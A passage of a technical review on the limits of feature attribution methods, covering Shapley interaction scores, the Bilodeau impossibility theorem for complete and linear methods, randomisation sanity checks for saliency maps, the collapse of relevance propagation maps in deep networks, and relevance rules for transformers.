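| (0, 1) | 1 | ½ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | ½ |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both features are on and the baseline weights all four inputs equally. Each model averages ½ on the baseline and returns 0 at (1, 1), so its scores must add up to −½.

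In the exactly-one model, learning that one feature is on leaves the expected output at ½, because the other feature is equally likely to be on or off. Learning that the other is also on lowers the expected output to 0. The feature learned second therefore gets the whole −½, so each feature averages −¼ over the two orders. In the additive model, each feature lowers the expected output by ¼ in either order. The Shapley values are therefore (−¼, −¼) for both models.

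Someone at (1, 1) who wants a higher output needs different advice for each model, but the scores don't show this. Switching both features off raises the additive model's output to 1 but leaves the exactly-one model's output at 0. Under the exactly-one model, the best move is to switch off only one feature.

### Interaction scores and their cost

A pairwise interaction score can tell these models apart. It compares the effect of adding two features together with the sum of their separate effects:

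$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

$T$ is the set of other features already present. With only two features, $T$ is empty and there is nothing to average. The exactly-one model scores $0-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac12=-\tfrac12$, and the additive model scores $0-\tfrac14-\tfrac14+\tfrac12=0$. With $d$ features, the Shapley interaction index averages over all the sets $T$:

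$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

The same idea extends to groups of three or more features.

Two models can also have the same interaction score but work differently. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an OR model, which returns 1 if either feature is on, with an AND model, which requires both. With the same baseline as before, the OR model at (1, 1) and the AND model at (1, 0) both have an interaction score of −¼ and a Shapley value of ⅛ for $x_1$. In the OR model, $x_1$ is redundant because $x_2$ is enough by itself. In the AND model, $x_1$ has no effect because $x_2$ is off. Switching $x_2$ on would raise the AND model's output to 1, whereas in the OR model it is already on. The Shapley value of $x_2$ does distinguish the two cases, since it is ⅛ for the OR model and −⅜ for the AND model.

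Oh proposes using two measurements to describe how each feature acts. The standalone effect is the change in output when the feature's actual value is put into a typical background case. The in-context effect is the change in output when a background value replaces the feature's value in the actual case. Oh compares the two effects, checks how the remaining features affect the output without this one, and gives the feature a label such as "standalone", "amplified", "redundant" or "gated" (switched off by another feature). On fitted models with known logic, interaction scores alone never separated redundant features from gated ones, while Oh's labels were right about 75% of the time in each case. Shapley interaction scores did about as well once Oh combined them with the scores of the remaining features, so they can help separate the two, but only when more than one number is used.

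Oh then applied the labels to random forests trained on four real datasets. Depending on the dataset, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with almost equal SHAP values had different labels. These figures are a rough guide to how often features with almost equal scores behave differently, because they cover only the 812 clearest labels out of 3,360 and the labels depend on thresholds Oh chose.

One of the forests predicted medical insurance charges. Smoking raised its predictions by an amount that depended on BMI. The interaction between smoking and other features added an average of $7,198 to the effect of smoking alone for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more, and subtracted $8,804 for smokers with a lower BMI. The first figure comes from only seven people, but the gap is large. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" would lower the predicted charge far more for a smoker with the higher BMI.

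Interaction scores take much more computation as the number of features grows. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and an exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^{100}$ subsets of the features. Kang and colleagues reported in *SPEX* (2025) that earlier extensions of SHAP to interactions handled only about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that most interactions are zero, but it needs tens of thousands of runs of the model (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, *ProxySPEX*, 2025). ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to a sample of a language model's outputs and then searches the trees for interactions. It needed a tenth as many runs as SPEX and reconstructed the language model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give one score per feature.

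The fastest current methods rely on surrogates of this kind. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit trees, compute the trees' interactions exactly, and can then add a correction for the difference between the trees and the model. Without the correction, the scores describe the trees. With it, they can be very noisy, because the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to

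$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{m}$$

for interactions among $k\ge 2$ of $n$ features, given $m$ runs of the model. With 100 features, triples need about 100 times as many runs as pairs for the same bound. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. Their method had lower errors than earlier ones across 54 datasets, so interaction scores are now practical for many models, at least for pairs.

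Even a full set of interaction scores shows only what happens when features switch between present and absent. It doesn't cover the values in between, so it doesn't show how the model would respond if an applicant earned 10% more.

### Correlated features in a credit model

Scores can also mislead when features do not interact. *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on a blog for Bank of England staff, tested this on simulated data with correlations like those in credit records, where loan amount and monthly repayment tend to rise together. Each dataset had 50,000 rows and 50 features, and the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe a model as a whole. They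 repeated this 500 times.

The rankings almost matched the true weights when the features were independent. With mildly correlated features (median correlation about 0.2), the typical rank correlation with the true weights fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Some of these errors may come from the models rather than the explanations. The test compares each ranking with the weights that generated the data, and a forest may have learned to use monthly repayment where the true formula uses loan amount. An explanation that ranks repayment first would then describe the forest correctly, but a lender who used it to tell customers what drives default would still be wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result that no complete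 ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable from one model to the next.

### One feature is enough

A model with a single feature has no interactions or correlations, yet its score can still point the wrong way. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare $f(t)=t$ with a function that rises to 2 and then falls to 1:

$$g(t)=\begin{cases}4t & t\le \tfrac12\\ 3-2t & t>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

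Completeness requires the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 for both functions. Integrated Gradients also gives 1 for both, since the average slope of $g$ between 0 and 1 is $\tfrac12\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot(-2)=1$. But at the input, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −2, so raising $t$ from 1 to 1.1 increases $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.8. Someone who wants a higher output would have to raise $t$ for $f$ and lower it for $g$.

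Two functions can also behave the same way near the input but get different scores. Consider a third function that falls from 3 at $t=0$ to ½ at $t=\tfrac12$ and equals $t$ from there on. It behaves exactly like $f$ near the input, but its score is $1-3=-2$.

Both cases arise because the baseline is far from the input. The score depends on the output at those two points, whatever the function does between them. With a baseline of 0.99, the scores of $f$ and $g$ would be 0.01 and −0.02, which have the right signs but would explain only a tiny part of the output.

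### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

They treat the user's problem as a test between two hypotheses. For instance, the user may want to know whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases near the input. The user sees only the scores and follows some rule for choosing an answer, which may include an element of chance. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the output rises, and sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer when it falls. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. Someone who ignores the scores and says "falls" with probability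 $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can guarantee more than this:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

It requires two conditions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. An all-black image or a typical training set meets this condition. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that follow any chosen pattern near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The scores do reveal the slopes of linear models, which lack this flexibility.

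The proof generalises the example of $f$ and $g$:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input, such as a rising line, and any target score.
2. Build a model with this behaviour near the input that depends only on feature $j$. By completeness and linearity, its score for $j$ is its output at the input minus its average output on the baseline.
3. Adjust the model away from the input until that average gives the target score. This does not affect its behaviour near the input.
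4. Repeat the steps with a falling line and the same target score.

The two models have the same scores, so any rule based only on the scores outputs "falls" with the same probability $q$ for both. The rule is therefore correct with probability $1-q$ for the rising model and $q$ for the falling one. Specificity is then at most $1-q$ and sensitivity at most $q$, which gives the inequality.

The argument applies to any two kinds of behaviour, including depending on a feature and ignoring it, so a score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, the trials' measure of patient survival.

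The theorem concerns what users cannot learn from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, since completeness and linearity are compatible, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also goes further than the "no free lunch" result of Han and colleagues, because the explanation fails in the neighbourhood the user asked about, rather than in some neighbourhood that may be far from the input.

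### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice. As a first step, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score at $x=1$ has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under certain baselines. For $n=2$, a baseline with mean 0 and a mean square between ½ and 1 gives the wrong sign about 30% of the time. The theorem does not apply to these models because they are far too simple.

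They then ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tabular, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone. The other three were standard small-image datasets of digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in random seed, and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples.

To find the true answer for each feature, the team made 20 copies of the example, moved the feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range in the data, and recorded the outputs. This gave the answers to two questions:

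- **Recourse.** Is the average output higher when the feature goes up or when it goes down? The test predicted "up" when the feature's score was above a threshold.
- **Spurious features.** Does moving the feature change the output by an unusually large amount, compared with the same move on other examples? The test predicted "yes" when the size of the score, regardless of sign, was above a threshold.

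Trying 40 thresholds for each test showed how many correct detections each method could achieve for a given rate of false alarms.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, but neither baseline was reliable. On the tabular data, three local methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME) sometimes did much better than chance, but they also failed in many cases. On the images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because networks learn simpler functions there. Results were similar whether the features moved by 1% or 50% of their range.

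The recourse and spurious-feature tests favour local methods because they make small changes to one feature while holding the others fixed. Han and colleagues found a similar effect when they altered features in different ways. The bias is fair here, since someone seeking recourse is asking about exactly this kind of change. The image results are harder to apply because the team treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels per example, while people usually read an image attribution by region. The failure on single pixels does not show that a map of larger regions would fail.

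### What the theorem leaves open

In the experiments, the scores were little better than guesses even though the networks came from ordinary training on real data. This weakens the usual reply to the theorem, which is that trained models are not worst cases. The theorem does concern worst cases, because specificity and sensitivity are guarantees over every model in a rich class, and one pair of contrived functions is enough to defeat them. A user who knows more about the model can do better. If a lender builds a credit model whose output can never fall as income rises, a positive SHAP value for income is consistent with the direction of the effect, but the lender would know that direction without computing any scores.

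Another reply is that the theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear. The gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient can distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not, with no errors. The difficulty is knowing what counts as small enough. If the slope can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of the feature, then for a change of size $h$,

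$$|f(x+h)-f(x)-f'(x)h|\le \tfrac12\beta h^2.$$

The gradient therefore gives the right direction for changes smaller than $2|f'(x)|/\beta$. With a slope of 1 and $\beta=4$, that limit is ½. Without a value for $\beta$, we don't know how large a change can be before the gradient becomes unreliable.

The scores can still be accurate when the theorem applies. A score of 1 for $f$ and $g$ correctly measures how far the output is from its value at the baseline, but it doesn't show how to change that output.

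### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can find out more directly how it responds to a change by making the change and looking at the output. Two runs with one feature switched off and a third with both off are enough to distinguish the exactly-one model from the additive one. For an applicant who could earn £5,000 more, one more run with the higher income gives the model's new score.

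Questions about a range of values take more runs. Suppose a feature can rise by up to $\delta$, and the user wants to know whether the output stays at zero or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. Suppose also that the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. If it reaches $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must be above zero for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. A random point in the range falls in this region with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, unless the edge of the range cuts the region short. The chance that at least one of $n$ random runs detects the effect is therefore

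$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and there are no false alarms. For $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each run succeeds with probability 0.4, so five runs detect the effect more than 90% of the time. If the peak is at the edge of the range, it takes 11.

With $p$ features moving together, the probability for each run falls to $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^p$. Reaching the same 90% chance takes about 22,000 runs for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and about 210 million for 20. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no way of choosing the runs can do much better in the worst case. Direct querying therefore takes few runs for a specific question about a few features, but it cannot replace a general search for anything that might affect the output.

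It has other limits too. Applicants usually cannot run a lender's model, so the lender must run it for them. The inputs also need to make sense together. For example, nobody would offer a smaller loan with the same monthly repayment, and the model may respond strangely to one. The answer also covers only the model's output, so it does not show that the same change would make the applicant more likely to repay. Within these limits, the answer gives a lender a better basis for advice than a list of scores. Cickovic and Serafino reach a similar conclusion and suggest examining how outputs change under structured "what if" variations of the inputs.

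### When is an explanation informative?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally what someone can rule out after seeing an explanation. Suppose a user knows what class a model belongs to, such as decision trees, and knows its prediction for one input. Many models in the class fit those facts. An explanation narrows them to the models that would receive the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this also narrows what the model could predict on other inputs. More precisely, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample of inputs, the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs that was previously possible.

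Whether an explanation passes depends on how complex the model might be.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even with a limit on the slope | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Any input that gets a different decision | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees with a known maximum depth |
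| The closest input that gets a different decision | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

SHAP fails for deep trees because the interventional scores at an input depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A tree with enough tiny leaves can produce any outputs on a finite sample of other points without changing the scores. The same is true of sums of one-feature trees with unlimited depth, although these should be the easiest case for SHAP because they have no interactions and it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. Explaining any finite number of additional inputs does not help.

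If an explanation gives the closest input that gets a different decision, every nearer input must get the same decision as the original. For example, if the nearest approved application has £3,000 less debt, a rejected applicant knows that no smaller change would have worked. But practical search algorithms rarely guarantee that they have found the closest such input. Without that guarantee, the applicant learns the model's decision for only one other input.

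An explanation meets this definition if it rules out some behaviour in even a tiny region, so it may still be useless for the user's purpose. But the definition is also strict, because it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. A developer who has examined thousands of explanations may have good reason to think that a model relies on a hospital's watermark, even though some unusual model that ignores the watermark would fit them all. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for debugging and exploring data. They are concerned with high-stakes uses, where people expect to draw reliable conclusions. The results cover only tabular data.

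For such uses, they recommend giving people information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. Someone given a gradient could then use a limit on how quickly the slope changes to judge how far to trust it. For large ensembles, the available limits may be too weak to help. For example, a forest of 1,000 trees of depth 10 is equivalent to a single tree that could be up to 10,000 levels deep.

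## Does an attribution take account of every layer of a deep network?

The theorems in the previous section treat a model as a single function from inputs to output. Some attribution methods instead work backwards through a network one layer at a time, and their scores can depend heavily on some layers and hardly at all on others. This matters most when the scores hardly depend on the last layers. In an image classifier, the early layers respond to edges and textures, and the last layers combine these into a score for each class. Scores that don't depend on the last layers can't explain why the network answered "cat" rather than "dog".

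### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and the electrocardiogram study also used a form of it. They randomised the weights of the last layer, then those of the layer before it as well, and so on until no trained layers were left, checking at each stage whether the map had changed. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

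They tested Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They compared the maps before and after randomisation using four measures:

- the rank correlation of the scores, including their signs
- the rank correlation of the sizes of the scores, ignoring signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical
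- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of the edges in each map.

Maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did not change however many layers were random. A bug in the original code exaggerated this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the code kept both kinds of map identical when the early layers were randomised. But when they randomised the last layer in their own tests, guided backpropagation maps still stayed the same.

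Integrated Gradients and gradient times input produced maps of a bird that still looked like the bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. Similarity measures that ignore signs stayed high, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost immediately. This difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. A black background pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0 whatever the gradient is, while a bright pixel tends to get a large positive or negative score. Random weights therefore scramble the signs but leave the outline of the object.

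Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. Some of the attribution maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so these maps are plausible without being faithful.

In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than chance on new images. Maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differed substantially from those for networks trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

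### How relevance propagation works

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output $f(x)$ and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the input. In the basic rule, each unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down in proportion to what each lower unit $i$ contributed to it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k a_kw_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

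Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $j$. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share the offsets absorb. In a ReLU network without offsets, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so the two lower units get 30 and −29 times the relevance of the unit above. The $\alpha\beta$ rule avoids this by normalising positive and negative contributions separately:

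$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{[a_iw_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k[a_kw_{kj}]^+}-\beta\,\frac{[a_iw_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k[a_kw_{kj}]^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1,$$

where $[u]^+$ is the positive part of $u$ and $[u]^-$ is the size of its negative part. For a unit with relevance 1 and contributions of 3 and −1, the rules give:

| Rule | Contribution of 3 | Contribution of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.5 | −0.5 |
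| $\alpha=2,\ \beta=1$ | 2 | −1 |
| $\alpha=1,\ \beta=0$ | 1 | 0 |

The version with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ is the $z^+$ rule, which ignores negative contributions. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use it. The rule produces smooth maps that are easy to read, and researchers have used it to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

### Why the later layers drop out

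Each step of relevance propagation multiplies a list of relevances by a matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to unit $i$. The final map is therefore

$$R=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_k\,v,$$

where $Z_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the input and $v$ is the relevance at the top. Under the $z^+$ rule, no entry of these matrices is negative.

Suppose that a network has two units in each layer, and that every layer uses the matrix

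$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the two top units stand for "cat" and "dog". To explain "cat", we start with $v=(1,0)$, which picks out the first column of the product. To explain "dog", we start with $v=(0,1)$, which picks out the second.

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
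| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

With one layer, the two maps have different top features. With two, both rank the first feature higher. With five, they are almost identical, and any starting relevance $(v_1,v_2)$ gives roughly $(v_1+v_2)$ times $(0.57,0.43)$. The layers near the output can change only the map's scale, not its pattern, and software usually removes that change by rescaling maps before displaying them.

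The gap shrinks because each layer averages. If the columns are $(a,1-a)$ and $(b,1-b)$, each layer multiplies the gap by $a-b$, which is 0.3 here. When all the shares lie between 0 and 1, $a-b$ is smaller than 1 in size, unless the two units draw on entirely separate inputs. With negative shares, $a-b$ can exceed 1 in size. For example, the columns $(1.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,1.5)$ double the gap at every layer.

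Sixt and colleagues proved the general result. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, and suppose that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product of the sequence then converges to a matrix of rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single list $c$:

$$Z_1Z_2Z_3\cdots=c\,\gamma^{\top},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\,\gamma^{\top}v=(\gamma\cdot v)\,c.$$

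Whatever $v$ is, the result is a multiple of $c$. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix are arrows that form the edges of a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces these arrows with positive mixtures of them, which lie inside the cone. The cone narrows with each layer until only one direction remains.

The theorem is about infinitely many layers, so how far it applies to a real network depends on how quickly the columns converge. In simulations with random positive matrices about the size of those in VGG-16, an image network with 16 weight layers, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers slow convergence across an image because each unit takes input from only a small patch. The relevances at each location can converge while the balance between distant locations still depends on the later layers.

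### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested the effect on VGG-16, on ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and connections that skip some of them, and on a six-layer network, using 200 images. They used three tests:

- **Changing the class.** They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. For the methods that converge, the SSIM was very close to 1. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8.
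- **Randomising the weights.** The same methods gave nearly unchanged maps even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.
- **Randomising the relevance.** They left the weights alone, started the backward pass from two unrelated random lists, and measured the cosine similarity of the results as they moved towards the input. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Nearly all the methods with modified backward rules reached at least 0.99.

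In one example, they used the $z^+$ rule to make attribution maps for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores on the same image. After they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the maps were practically identical.

The methods that failed were Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, LRP with the usual settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, guided backpropagation and three related methods. The setting $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ allows negative shares, but too few to stop the convergence. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. It discards negative signals, so its backward pass is not a product of matrices, and earlier theoretical work found that it partly reconstructs the input image.

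This failure could go unnoticed for a long time because the standard image datasets mostly show one object per picture, so a map that highlights the most prominent object will look right whichever class it is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues accept that the methods may still be useful for some tasks. For example, local, low-level features may be enough to show signs of Alzheimer's disease in a scan, because the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting evidence.

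### Methods that escape

DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward rule, apart from the basic LRP rule, that did not converge. It compares each activation with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back, a procedure that also extends to stacked models. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, but lets each feed the other:

$$r^+_{\text{lower}}=W^+r^+_{\text{upper}}+W^-r^-_{\text{upper}}.$$

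This holds for lower units whose activation is above its reference value. $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights. A negative weight turns negative relevance from above into positive relevance below, so evidence against a class can still change the pattern of the map. When Sixt and colleagues removed the second term and its counterpart in the negative total, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

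The gradient is also computed through a product of matrices, but these contain the network's actual weights, including the negative ones, so the product does not collapse to one direction. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad average gradients, so they share this property. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP use only the network's inputs and outputs, so a layer affects their scores to the extent that it affects the outputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) confirmed that such methods reliably pass the randomisation test, on networks ranging from a small one for wine quality to ResNet-50.

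Several repairs to relevance propagation add negative values at the top of the network. A common one uses the basic rule for the final fully connected layers and the $\alpha\beta$ rule for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues found that the later layers could only brighten or dim whole regions, not change which details stood out within them. On ResNet-50, it did not solve the problem. Another repair subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This brings out differences between classes, but when the two maps are almost identical, very little is left.

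The fault persists in some newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, which applies relevance propagation to a network rewritten as the difference of two convex functions. Randomising the final layers of VGG-16 barely changed the maps, which had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 with the originals. The maps changed more in versions that begin splitting at a later layer.

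### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomization test cannot rank attribution methods. Binder and several co-authors had helped develop LRP, but their objections apply to any method.

Their first objection concerns the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

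where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor close to zero. A "method" that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an ideal score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may come from their noisiness. The treatment of signs also matters. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, who showed that their method passes if the comparison keeps the signs and fails if it drops them.

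Binder and colleagues also point to two studies in which the same methods did well or badly depending on the data and the model. The black backgrounds of digit images are an obvious source of such differences, since any method that multiplies by the input assigns them zero attribution both before and after randomisation.

The order of randomisation raises a deeper problem. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers as they were, so the network is still a function of the same learned features:

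$$f(x)=g(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ is the intact part and $g$ the random part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of grass, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it. A faithful map should give the grass a score near zero both times, and the two maps will be partly alike. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose that one group of $n_L$ units has activations at least $K$ times as large as those of another group of $n_S$ units, and that both feed a unit with random weights. If the strong group contributes a positive amount, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

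$$\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}\right).$$

This is about 3% for groups of equal size and $K=10$, and rises to 25% if the weak units are 100 times as numerous. The result covers a single unit, though maps from VGG-16 showed the same tendency. In networks with skip connections, randomising one layer may hardly change the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

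They conclude that the test should be used only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the map. Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

These criticisms weaken the case against methods whose maps keep only some resemblance, but the case against the $z^+$ rule still holds. Two of the three tests by Sixt and colleagues do not change the trained weights. Faithful maps for "cat" and "dog" may both ignore the grass, but they should not match almost everywhere when the two scores depend on different evidence. Noise cannot explain the result either, because it lowers SSIM and these methods scored close to 1.

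### Revised tests

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two changes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over noisy samples before comparing the maps, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Efficient MPRT measures how complex the explanation is before and after randomising the whole network, instead of comparing maps, and a method passes if the complexity rises. Randomising the whole network at once also removes the dependence on layer order. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) developed both versions further. A rise in complexity is still indirect evidence, because it shows that the weights affect the map but not that they affect it in the right way.

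Recent studies of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to mix information between them, show that the choice of measure remains a problem. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between patches in the new and original maps was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which is misleading because the maps are smooth and have no negative values. Two unrelated maps with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of $1/(1+0.2^2)\approx0.96$. For Integrated Gradients, the cosine similarity fell to 0.628.

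Other transformer maps have passed randomisation tests. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of DeiT-small from the top down and found that its maps broke down. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its HiT model and reported that the rank correlation was low, although the Pearson correlation was higher. Both papers tested maps that their own researchers had designed.

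### Relevance rules for transformers

Relevance propagation needs new rules for transformers. In an attention step, each patch or word (each token) receives a weighted average of "value" vectors from all the tokens, and the weights themselves depend on the input:

$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV.$$

The model computes the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the tokens with learned weights, and $d$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. The weights in $A$ change with the input, which breaks the rule that the total relevance stays the same. Layer normalisation also breaks this rule because it rescales each token by its own mean and variance. One solution is to hold $A$ and the normalisation fixed and pass relevance through $V$ only. Another method, AttnLRP, also passes relevance back through the softmax and the product of $Q$ and $K$.

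Attribution rules that hold attention weights fixed trace how the network uses the information it attends to, but they leave out how it computes those weights. Suppose a token attends equally to two others, whose values are 2 and 0. The output is 1, and the rules assign all the relevance to the first token. If the second token were absent, the first would get all the attention and the output would be 2. The second token therefore halves the output but gets a relevance score of zero.

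*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested relevance rules on the transformer ViT-B/16 with 565 photographs. After weight randomisation, maps from the $\alpha\beta$ rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, ignoring signs, the highest of any method tested. However, the weights that produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and the layer normalisation kept their trained values, so some of the resemblance may be legitimate. That caveat does not apply to VGG-16, where a stabilised form of the basic rule still kept a correlation of 0.341.

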